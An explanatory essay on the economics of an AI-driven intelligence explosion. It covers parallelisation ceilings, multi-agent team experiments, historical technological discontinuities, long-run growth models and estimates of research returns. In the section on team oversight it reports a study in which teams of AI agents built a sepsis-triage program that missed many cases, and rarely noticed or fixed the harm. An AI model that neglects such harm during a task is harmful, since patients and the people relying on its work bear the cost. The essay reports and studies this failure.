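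The speedup from 20 million artificial researchers depends much more on λ than on their exact number. Suppose a company with 2,000 human researchers gains 20 million artificial ones of the same quality, roughly a 10,000-fold increase. If λ is 1, research goes 10,000 times as fast. If λ is 0.75, the value in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), it goes 1,000 times as fast. At 0.5 it goes 100 times as fast, and at 0.25 only ten times. In that last case, a tenfold error in the size of the workforce would change the speed by less than a factor of two.

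Chan and colleagues warn that the equation may not hold for so much labour. Economists have tested it only against growth of a few per cent a year.

### A ceiling on useful work

Trammell points out that more researchers help only if they can do different things at the same time and then combine the results. A carmaker that builds a second identical factory makes twice as many cars, but a laboratory that hires a second team to do exactly the same research gets only a second, nearly worthless copy of the same discovery.

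Some experiments have to wait for the results of others. A training run is itself a long chain of calculations, many of which need the result of an earlier one. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but only technical advances, such as faster chips, can shorten each chain. Trammell calculates that a company could never have enough chips to try every possible model at once and keep the best. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could only be zero or one, there would be two to the power of ten trillion possible models. With today's technology, the building needed to store them all would be so big that light could have crossed only a tiny fraction of it since the universe began.

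Coordination also takes effort. Ten researchers form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and 20 million form about 200 trillion, so a large workforce needs some way to decide who should know what. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also raises the possibility that a growing workforce would first take on the work easiest to split. Researchers added later would face tasks that are harder to split, so λ would fall as the workforce grew.

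In Trammell's model, useful research effort $E$ is the smaller of two quantities:

$$E = \min(L, P)$$

Here $L$ is research labour, and $P$ is the most labour that can be used at once with current tools and forms of organisation, which Trammell calls "parallelization technology". If $P$ is one million, a company with 20 million artificial researchers gets no more from them than it would from one million.

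His example is a factory that makes robots and wants to make them faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers will double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at the same time, which would raise $P$, but somebody has to develop it first. The ceiling therefore depends on the tools available at the time and can rise later.

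Whether automated research keeps accelerating then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research labour, the usual result still holds. If it rises more slowly than labour but faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but not keep it rising indefinitely.

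The table shows the three cases with invented numbers. Each doubling of the technology lets the company run four times as many AI researchers, λ and β are both 0.6, and the first doubling takes a year. The company always has at least as many researchers as it can use.

| When the technology doubles, the ceiling on useful researchers | The next doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruples | 34% less time | 2.9 years |
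| Rises 2.8-fold | 19% less time | 4.7 years |
| Doubles | The same time | 10 years |

Even in the bottom row, the technology improves about a thousandfold in ten years.

Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to divide the work, so historical data is little guide to what would happen if millions of researchers arrived within months. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, train more efficiently. Keeping the time fixed helps separate the effect of adding researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. The results could show how many agents can work on a problem before extra ones mostly repeat work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that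 number.

### Copies as colleagues

AI systems have some large advantages over humans as research teammates. A human recruit needs years of education and then has to learn the project, while a new copy of an AI system starts with everything the other copies learned in training and can immediately read their code and experiment logs. Trammell thinks the switch from human to machine researchers could therefore bring a large one-time jump in $P$. He also notes that AI systems presumably won't leave to start a rival company.

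Solomonoff went further in the afterthought to his 1985 paper. He argued that a machine with $n$ times the processing capacity would have much more than $n$ times the scientific productivity, which in today's terms means a λ above 1. He reasoned that two scientists who work more or less independently get about twice as much done as one, but two who communicate very well get far more done. People communicate mainly in words and have very poor access to the concepts their colleagues use but don't put into words. The parts of one large machine could share everything in full detail.

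This argument is about a single large machine, though. Today's agents mostly send each other text, as people do, so they have only part of the advantage he described. They read and write much faster than people, but they still have to put what they know into words.

The main disadvantage of copies of a model is that they think alike. Trammell writes that even a hundred copies of Einstein might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Similarly, suppose a hundred reviewers each have a 5% chance of noticing a flaw in an experiment. If their chances are independent, all hundred miss it only 0.6% of the time. If they all notice the same things, they miss it 95% of the time, as often as a single reviewer would.

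*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) directly tested the effect of sameness among agents. Groups of nine agents chose between services and left some of the available capacity unused. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, while in others each received a different one. Groups with different numbers wasted less capacity. Both conditions used the same overall set of numbers and prompts, so the difference came entirely from whether agents in a group received the same input. The task was a simple choice between services, but a laboratory that wants copies of an AI to try different research ideas faces a similar problem, and giving each copy a different random number may be part of the solution.

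Developers could also make the copies differ more deeply. Trammell expects them to eventually build AI teams that think in more varied ways than human teams do, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains.

### An explosion made of many minds

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next intelligence explosion to be plural and social, with billions of people working alongside an even larger number of AI agents. They reject the idea that the singularity will be one enormous mind improving itself.

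Their argument is partly historical. They claim that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of group rather than a better individual brain. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts didn't understand what they did for the economy, but the system worked anyway. In this view, language models continue the sequence because they learn from the written record of people thinking together.

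Evans and his co-authors imagine an agent that splits a hard problem among copies of itself. A copy that gets stuck starts a smaller group, which dissolves once it finds the answer. They want designers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. Their example is a courtroom, which works because the roles of judge, lawyer and jury are well defined no matter who fills them.

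Evans and colleagues are closer to Hanson than to Yudkowsky on how an intelligence explosion would unfold. But the history of writing and bureaucracy gives little guidance about speed, since both took centuries or longer to transform societies. A "plural" intelligence also need not be widely shared. In *AI 2027*, one company owns all the copies. Evans and colleagues object that the idea of a single mind leads to policies "aimed at preventing a technology that may never exist". Some of those policies could still be useful against a society of copies under one owner.

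Their main evidence from AI is *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study that two of them co-wrote. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models of similar origin. Another AI model then checked the working for four signs of conversation: questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint, conflicts between viewpoints, and attempts to reconcile them.

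After adjusting for length, the researchers found that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to change viewpoint. The AI model also counted the "voices" in each text. On transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, it matched text to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers but only 69% with four, so its estimates of the voices in a model's reasoning are approximate.

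To test whether conversation improves reasoning, the researchers used a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model solved arithmetic puzzles. In one puzzle, the model had to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example as $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy over 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, while pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

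Strengthening randomly chosen conversational patterns helped much less, only about four percentage points more than strengthening random non-conversational ones. Most of the doubling therefore seems to come from something specific to that one pattern. With it strengthened, the model also checked its results against the target far more often, which a careful person does when working alone.

In a third experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small model on the puzzles and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. It began to question and contradict itself, although it wasn't rewarded for this. Showing a model examples of conversational reasoning beforehand sped up its training. After 40 steps it solved about 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for a model that had seen only monologues. The conversational version stayed far ahead with one of the two base models, but with the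 other, a version that had seen no examples of either kind eventually caught up.

The study is good evidence that a model reasons better when it questions its first idea. It is weak evidence for a plural explosion, because one model wrote every "voice", and the voices had the same knowledge and no work to divide. It could even support the opposite view, since a laboratory may need separate agents less if one model can carry out the whole argument by itself. *Avalon-M1* (2026) makes the related observation that the gain from coordination shrinks as the single agent gets stronger.

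### What happens as teams grow

Studies of human groups give some support to the idea that organisation matters as well as ability. In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues gave small groups a variety of tasks. Groups that did well at one kind of task tended to do well at others, but the intelligence of their members only weakly predicted how well they did. Groups did better when their members were good at reading other people's feelings and when nobody dominated the conversation. The groups had no more than five members, so the results can't show how thousands would work together.

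In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to running the experiment Trammell proposed. They gave up to 100 copies of a fairly small language model twelve hours on each of twelve tasks, which included speeding up code for AI chips, writing computer-checked proofs and attacking a web browser. Each team shared a forum and had no manager, and only the best solution counted.

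On one machine-learning task, a small team of ten agents scored 79.0 points, while the best of ten agents working alone scored 69.1 and a single agent averaged 52.1. The agents on the team must have gained something from each other that ten separate attempts didn't provide. Doubling a single agent's time from six hours to twelve helped much less, raising its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7.

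The researchers tried single teams of up to 100 agents on four of the tasks, and on all four, teams of 100 scored lower than teams of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. A large group tends to settle on one approach, while ten small groups are more likely to try several.

Separate attempts also have diminishing returns. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 independent attempts is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 million is about 5.4 above it. So 200,000 times as many attempts would roughly double the distance between the best score and the mean. Adding very large numbers of researchers who don't learn from each other is therefore a poor way to produce an intelligence explosion, at least where one attempt covers the whole problem.

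The peak at 64 agents may be specific to the model and the simple forum. *Agensh* (2026) found no such peak when up to 1,024 agents spent six hours rebuilding Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. One agent's version passed 34% of the tests, while 128 agents passed 51% and 1,024 passed 55%. At the half-hour checkpoint, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests, a level that 32 agents needed 60 minutes to reach and eight needed 90. Sixteen times as many agents were thus about three times as fast, which gives a rough estimate of 0.4 for λ.

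That estimate is crude because it depends on one program and a few checkpoints half an hour apart. It is probably also too high for research, since rebuilding an existing program is easier to divide than finding out something new. The benefit of collaboration also varies by task. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel scored 21% better than one on one optimisation problem, but no better at improving nanochat, a small language model.

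The most striking result so far came in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. They proved that the equations for the flow of fluids can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. In the group that found the proof, about 10,000 agents worked at once and could communicate with each other. OpenAI began on September 1 and had a computer-checked proof by September 6, according to a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, who puts the output at about 300 billion tokens. By the measure Chan's group used, that output equals 600,000 days of research, or 2,400 years of work for one person.

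A huge group of agents can make a major discovery within a week. It is unclear how much the group's size contributed because, as *Avalon-M1* notes, nobody gave the problem to a single agent for comparison. OpenAI's researchers also did some of the coordinating by choosing which version of the problem each group received, moving agents between problems and carrying insights from one group to another. Unlike much AI research, a proof doesn't have to wait for a training run to finish.

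### Who looks after the whole

Coordination itself can take little computation. In the research system that *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) tested, the directing agent used at most 0.51% of the tokens. Teams seem to lose more through work that no member treats as its own.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it than when a single agent did. The gap was 36 and 35 points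 for two other recent models, and no more than about five for the two weakest.

The agents on a team mostly kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely to test the whole program on real data, to notice the harm it would do, or to try to fix any harm they noticed. Across all the models, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety goals first.

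Teams built a less safe program but not necessarily a worse one overall, because missing more cases also saved money. The gap also didn't consistently grow with the models' ability. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. The study didn't measure the speed of research, but the failure it describes could slow research down, since a laboratory gains little from many finished parts if nobody checks whether they work together.

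*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that had to share a scarce resource. In one of its four settings, between four and sixteen researchers each had an agent, and all the agents drew on one overnight computing budget that was too small for everyone's jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other completed work worth 30% of the best possible total, while a single agent serving all the researchers reached 64%. In the larger teams, many agents did nothing. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

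These agents worked for people with competing wishes, so they probably lost more than copies working for one laboratory would. But a laboratory with too few chips would also have to decide whose experiments run first, and the same study suggests that simple rules can help a great deal. In another of its tests, four agents competed to get their changes into a shared program before a deadline. Without such rules, they achieved about 80% of the best possible value. They achieved 97% when Paliskara and colleagues told them the order of priority and had a team leader drop the last change on the list. A single agent serving everyone achieved 92% to 93%.

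However, in experiments by Wang and colleagues, teams in which one agent assigned the work did worse than teams without a manager. Leaders may be more useful for dividing a fixed budget than for guiding a search when nobody yet knows the right direction, and AI research involves both.

If better instructions can remove much of the loss, developers could raise Trammell's ceiling in days, without new chips or a new model. It is unclear how far such improvements extend. In the computing-budget experiment, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent when a leader was told to put the most valuable jobs first, but teams of sixteen had no such advantage.

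## What past technology and past research show

Experiments with teams of agents last hours or days. The historical record is much longer, though nobody in it could copy a trained researcher.

### How often technologies jump

Most of the historical evidence on sudden jumps comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace and her colleagues extended until 2020. They started with inventions that looked likely to have caused a jump, such as the printing press, penicillin and the atomic bomb, and asked the public for more. Discover reported that they offered $50 to $500 for a strong example. For each invention, they looked for something measurable that it might have changed, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

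AI Impacts measured a jump by how many years early it came. If a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year, reaching 800 would take 100 years at that rate. A machine that reaches 800 after five years is therefore 95 years early. AI Impacts counted jumps of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred "large". The team also judged by eye whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

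They found 88 jumps, 39 of them large. Most came from records too short or noisy to predict the next point confidently. Only ten events produced a large jump from a clear trend. The reasons in the table mostly follow *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), and several are guesses.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a century of pyramid building |
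| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Electricity replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The first cable had soon failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Paris |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft finally had the range |
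| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | A new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | New physics and enormous spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets finally had the range |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | A new class of materials |

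Transatlantic flight shows how smooth progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in liner speeds. But it couldn't fly far, and aircraft kept getting faster for 16 years before one could make the crossing. That aircraft was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace thinks someone who followed rocket speeds could have forecast the similar jump that came in 1957.

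These cases partly support both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Slightly worse aeroplanes did exist first, as Christiano would expect, but they were worthless on this measure until they could cross the ocean. AI research could follow the same pattern if AI systems improve steadily at every part of the work and eventually manage the last part too. People who tracked only the finished research would see a sudden jump, which they could have anticipated by tracking progress on the parts.

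Nuclear weapons are closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half the strength of TNT to about twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as strong, weight for weight. They depended on a chain reaction with a threshold, and by the time people understood that they were possible, it was already worth spending a fortune on them.

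Even so, AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in broader measures of usefulness. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. The first transatlantic telegraph, for example, took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Similarly, an AI system could improve suddenly on one test without suddenly becoming more valuable to its owner.

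The two AI trends in the collection were smooth. Between 1984 and 2018, the best chess program was never more than ten years ahead of the trend, and Grace notes that it was four years ahead at one point in 2008. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead, though the team had just two years of earlier results to compare it with.

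The ten-year threshold works better for slowly changing technologies, such as pyramids, than for AI. If AI software gets three times as efficient every year, ten years of progress at once would be a 59,000-fold gain. A breakthrough worth three years of progress, or a 27-fold gain, would transform the competition between laboratories, but AI Impacts would not have counted it. The study is therefore better evidence about enormous jumps than about the smaller ones that could start a fast take-off.

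About a third of the trends had a large, clear jump at some point, and such jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend. The chance of one in a given trend was roughly 0.1% per year. Because the team looked for jumps, all these figures are loose upper limits for similar technologies. Large jumps do happen, but these figures give little reason to expect one in a particular decade.

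Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the pace of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

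The size of British warships had been growing along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's giant ship, the *Great Eastern*, was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. It lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about four decades.

### Growth over the long run

World population once followed a similar curve but later departed from it. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, recounts that their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

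The economist Michael Kremer explained why the curve had fitted so well for so long. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology then improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. He also assumes that for most of history better technology led to more people instead of richer ones. If $p$ is population and $c$ is a constant, its growth rate is

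$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} = c\,p$$

Twice as many people therefore grow twice as fast, which leads to a vertical asymptote.

Kremer compared this with 38 population estimates covering a million years. In 300,000 BC there were perhaps a million people, and the population grew by 0.00044% a year. In 1650 there were 545 million, and it grew by 0.23% a year. The population was 545 times as large and grew about 510 times as fast, which is very close to proportional. Other dates fit much worse. Around 5000 BC the population grew about 16 times as fast as those two points would suggest, and between 200 and 400 AD it didn't grow at all. The oldest figures are little more than guesses.

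In a second test, which doesn't depend on the shape of one curve, Kremer compared societies that had no contact with each other. He found the ones that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. There are only a handful of such societies, but the result supports the idea that more potential inventors bring more inventions.

The curve stopped fitting after about 1960, when population growth peaked at 2% a year. Kremer's fuller model allows for this, because people may have fewer children once they become rich enough. The feedback loop weakened because more output no longer led to as many more people. Some forecasters think the old pattern could resume if an economy could use its extra output to make artificial researchers, which might restore that link. The same history also shows that a feedback loop can weaken long before anything becomes infinite.

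In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fits three growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time, to 54 estimates of world output since two million BC. He adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. The table shows his preferred version.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
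| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150 times as fast |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times as fast |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 times as fast |

If the next mode speeds up by one of these three ratios, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's illustration, such a mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

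The 54 estimates determine the shape of the curve, but the forecast of the next mode is based on only three ratios. One of them compares an economy with the size of animals' brains, so only two describe a change from one kind of economy to another, which is too few to show how much the next change might differ.

The result also depends heavily on how Hanson joins the modes. A simpler version that adds four exponential curves gives a next doubling time between about two and a half weeks and four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 announcement by Hanson, gave a range of one month to four years. By December 2000, Hanson estimated a doubling time measured in days, but wrote that the data only "weakly" suggested it.

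Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and using them to predict how much the economy would grow by 2000. The simpler version predicted 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold, while the version he prefers predicted 22-fold. His preferred version also implies that output should have doubled every 12 to 14 years in the first two decades of this century, as the industrial mode took over. Roodman finds that it took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. The 6.3-year doubling time Hanson uses to calculate the next mode may therefore be too short.

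Roodman returned to a single accelerating curve but allowed for random shocks such as plagues. In his model, the growth rate of world output is proportional to output raised to the power $B$. If $B$ is zero, growth is exponential, and if $B$ is 1, it follows Kremer's rule. Roodman estimated $B$ at 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC, which means the growth rate rises by about 46% each time output doubles. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047.

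A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* stresses that evidence against a $B$ of exactly 1 isn't evidence against every $B$ above zero. Someone can reject Kremer's strict proportionality and still think growth has sped up with size.

Roodman's model puts the chance that output never explodes at about one in $10^{69}$. That figure assumes the model is and will remain exactly right, which he doesn't believe, since infinite output is impossible. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks. It could collapse, or it could accelerate, most plausibly because of AI. His best argument is that economists find steady growth harder to explain than acceleration. American output per person has grown at about 1.7% a year since 1820, and standard models reproduce this only if economists build it in. The older data can't show whether these two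 centuries of steady growth are a pause in a longer acceleration or the end of it.

### Whether research effort pays enough

Data on individual technologies seem to suggest the opposite. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that the amount of research needed to keep various fields improving at a steady rate has risen steeply. Keeping the density of computer chips doubling every two years took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

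Rising difficulty alone doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, though people often cite it as evidence against one. Over those four decades chip density doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. The returns to research effort, $r$, were therefore around 5, far above the threshold of 1 at which fully automated research would accelerate. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's group measured spending, which buys equipment as well as people, so the return on labour alone would be lower.

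For AI itself, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presented evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research group Epoch AI later that year, Ho and Whitfill made new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured software quality by how much less computing power a newer algorithm needs to reach the same performance, and research effort by the number of published papers.

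The central estimates of $r$ lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues give 90% intervals, which should contain the true value nine times out of ten if the model is right. The interval for language models runs from 1.069 to 3.212, so its lower end is just above the threshold. The other two run from 0.727 to 2.094 and from 0.380 to 2.708, so they are consistent with either an explosion or a fizzle.

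The 17-month example from Chan's group uses the averages of these estimates ($\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$). Rerunning it with lower values of $\lambda$ shows how much this uncertainty matters. The first row of the table is the original example, and the other rows lower $\lambda$ but keep the same $\beta$ and the same first doubling of 4.5 months. The last two rows use the low ends of the two intervals that extend below 1.

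| $r$ | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for nine doublings | Pace at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 24% shorter | 17 months | 11 times as fast |
| 1 | The same | 3.4 years | The same |
| 0.727 | 21% longer | 8.2 years | 18% as fast |
| 0.380 | 54% longer | 34 years | 2% as fast |

Nine doublings make software about 500 times as good. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software could improve by a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion, so the fast case would still be far from the limit. Chan and colleagues add that $r$ must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits.

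A low $r$ wouldn't necessarily make the change gentle either. All the rows start from today's pace, but full automation could begin with a burst as millions of artificial researchers joined at once. Suppose $r$ was 0.8 and the burst made progress ten times as fast overnight. Progress would then slow to today's pace after about 27 months. By then the company would have made 74 months' worth of progress.

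### Why the estimates may mislead

The most serious problem is that computing power grew alongside research effort. Some improvements that look like better software work well only on a large scale. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought large gains to models trained with a great deal of computing power but fairly small gains to small ones. If chips had stayed scarce, the transformer would have helped less. Estimates of $r$ from a period of rapidly growing computing power would therefore be higher than the value for a fixed stock of chips.

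Research effort is also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill count papers and Chan's group counts authors, but neither is the same as labour. A count of language papers, for example, leaves out the computer vision research that largely produced the "residual connections" used in language models. If software quality doubles ten times while the number of papers in a field doubles six times, the estimate of $r$ is 1.67. But if the effort that really contributed doubled eight times, $r$ would be only 1.25, and if it doubled four times, $r$ would be 2.5. Ho and Whitfill think the true figure may be higher than their estimates, because research has probably grown more slowly at universities than at AI companies.

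For output, they had only an average rate of progress for each field, not a year-by-year record, which is too little to estimate $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately. They themselves call a $\lambda$ above 1 unrealistic, and hope that the ratio $r$ is more reliable than either $\lambda$ or $\beta$. The claim that $r$ is above 1 is therefore better supported than the figure of 17 months, which depends on the difference between $\lambda$ and $\beta$.

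The existing estimates also leave out most improvements made after a model's main training, such as better ways of using tools. Including these would raise $r$. The estimates measure how efficiently companies train models, but the number of artificial researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs them. Nobody knows whether research improves both equally. METR calls the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the feedback loop.

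Ho and Whitfill tried a second method that does not use papers. They estimate that from 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model software grew threefold. They give computing power about two-thirds of the weight in research, based on how the company divides its budget. These figures put $r$ at about 0.96, on the opposite side of the threshold from their first estimate, although both are reasonable measures of the same field.

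### Chips for experiments

The weight on computing power matters more, because a software intelligence explosion would multiply researchers but not chips. If chips count for two-thirds of research effort, doubling labour alone raises total effort by only 26%. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this would cut every estimate of $r$ to a third of its value, putting them all below 1. Only the very top of the interval for language models would stay above 1. With this correction, the nine doublings that took 17 months in the example would take more than 23 years.

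That calculation assumes a fixed relationship between labour and chips, in which extra labour can always make up for missing chips, but a lot of it is needed. A shortage of chips could actually slow research less than this implies, if it makes researchers think harder about which experiments to run, or more, if they sit idle until a machine is free.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily the companies could replace computing power with labour. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the first, labour was a good substitute for chips, so an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips looked possible. The second took into account that useful experiments may have to grow with the largest models, and it implied that extra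 researchers would achieve little without extra chips.

The second result holds even if software becomes more efficient. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least a hundredth of the computing power of the company's largest training run, and that run takes all the company's chips for three months. The company can then run at most 100 informative experiments in three months. If its software becomes twice as efficient, both the largest model and the experiments get better, but the limit is still 100 experiments.

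It is unclear whether experiments have to grow in this way. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and test, which favours the pessimistic version. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and millions of artificial researchers might improve those predictions. Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment that would randomly assign teams different budgets of computing power. This would provide much better evidence than company records in which chips and staff grew together.

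Even a real bottleneck could leave room for very fast progress. Economists describe how well one input replaces another with a number, $\rho$. When $\rho$ is negative, both inputs are essential. If labour and chips start with equal weight, and labour becomes unlimited while the chips stay fixed, the most that research can speed up is

$$2^{-1/\rho}$$

At $\rho = -1$, research could at most double in speed. At $-0.2$, the value that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines, the limit is about 30 times, and at $-0.1$ it is about 1,000 times. At 30 times today's speed, a year of software progress would take about 12 days. Forethought quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of $\rho$ for AI research, so we can infer almost nothing about how fast a take-off could be from the word "bottleneck" alone.

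Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the stock of chips keeps growing, automation can permanently speed up progress even when $r$ is too low for software to explode on its own. On Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, full automation would eventually raise the growth of software quality from threefold a year to about sixfold. This major change would depend on investors continuing to pay for the chips.

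### Tasks that resist automation

A shortage of chips would hold back all research equally, but the hardest step in a project can also hold back the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025), not the Charles Jones of the standard equation, models the second problem for any field of research, from software to cancer drugs. In his model, a project needs some of every task, and machines do a task only when they are cheaper than people. The speed of progress depends on the share of tasks machines do, how good they are at them, and how badly a weak task holds up the others.

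Suppose machines do half the tasks, at first for the same cost as people, and the bottlenecks are moderately strong (in Jones's notation, $\theta = -1$). If the machines then become infinitely cost-effective at their half, research on the same budget goes only four times as fast. Machines 100 times as cost-effective as people would already make it 3.3 times as fast. The table shows the limits for other shares of tasks, and for the extreme case in which a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions.

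| Share of tasks that machines do infinitely well | Moderate bottlenecks | Fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 100 times |

These are the same limits as in Tadepalli's model of efficiency and capability, and they make the last few tasks very valuable. Going from 90% to 99% of tasks raises the limit tenfold or a hundredfold, whereas making the machines better at the first 90% eventually does almost nothing.

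Computers became millions of times better at arithmetic, and telescopes and microscopes long ago surpassed the human eye, yet discovery didn't speed up nearly as much because people still had to choose the questions and interpret the results. But earlier machines each took over a narrow group of tasks, while AI systems have been taking over many kinds at once. The history of computers is therefore good evidence that partially automating research will disappoint, but weaker evidence that the automation will stay partial. Chan and colleagues say that researchers have no data on which tasks are likely to remain hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow AI research.

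Companies could measure one quantity in Jones's model, the machines' share of the research budget. A 1% improvement in the machines speeds up research by 1% multiplied by that share. In the example with half the tasks automated, the share starts at 50% and falls to 9% by the time the machines are 100 times as cost-effective as people, because almost all the money then goes to the people who do the other half. If AI's share of a laboratory's research budget falls while its models are improving, the remaining human tasks are probably slowing the work. If the share keeps rising, AI is probably still taking over new tasks fast enough to avoid the bottleneck.

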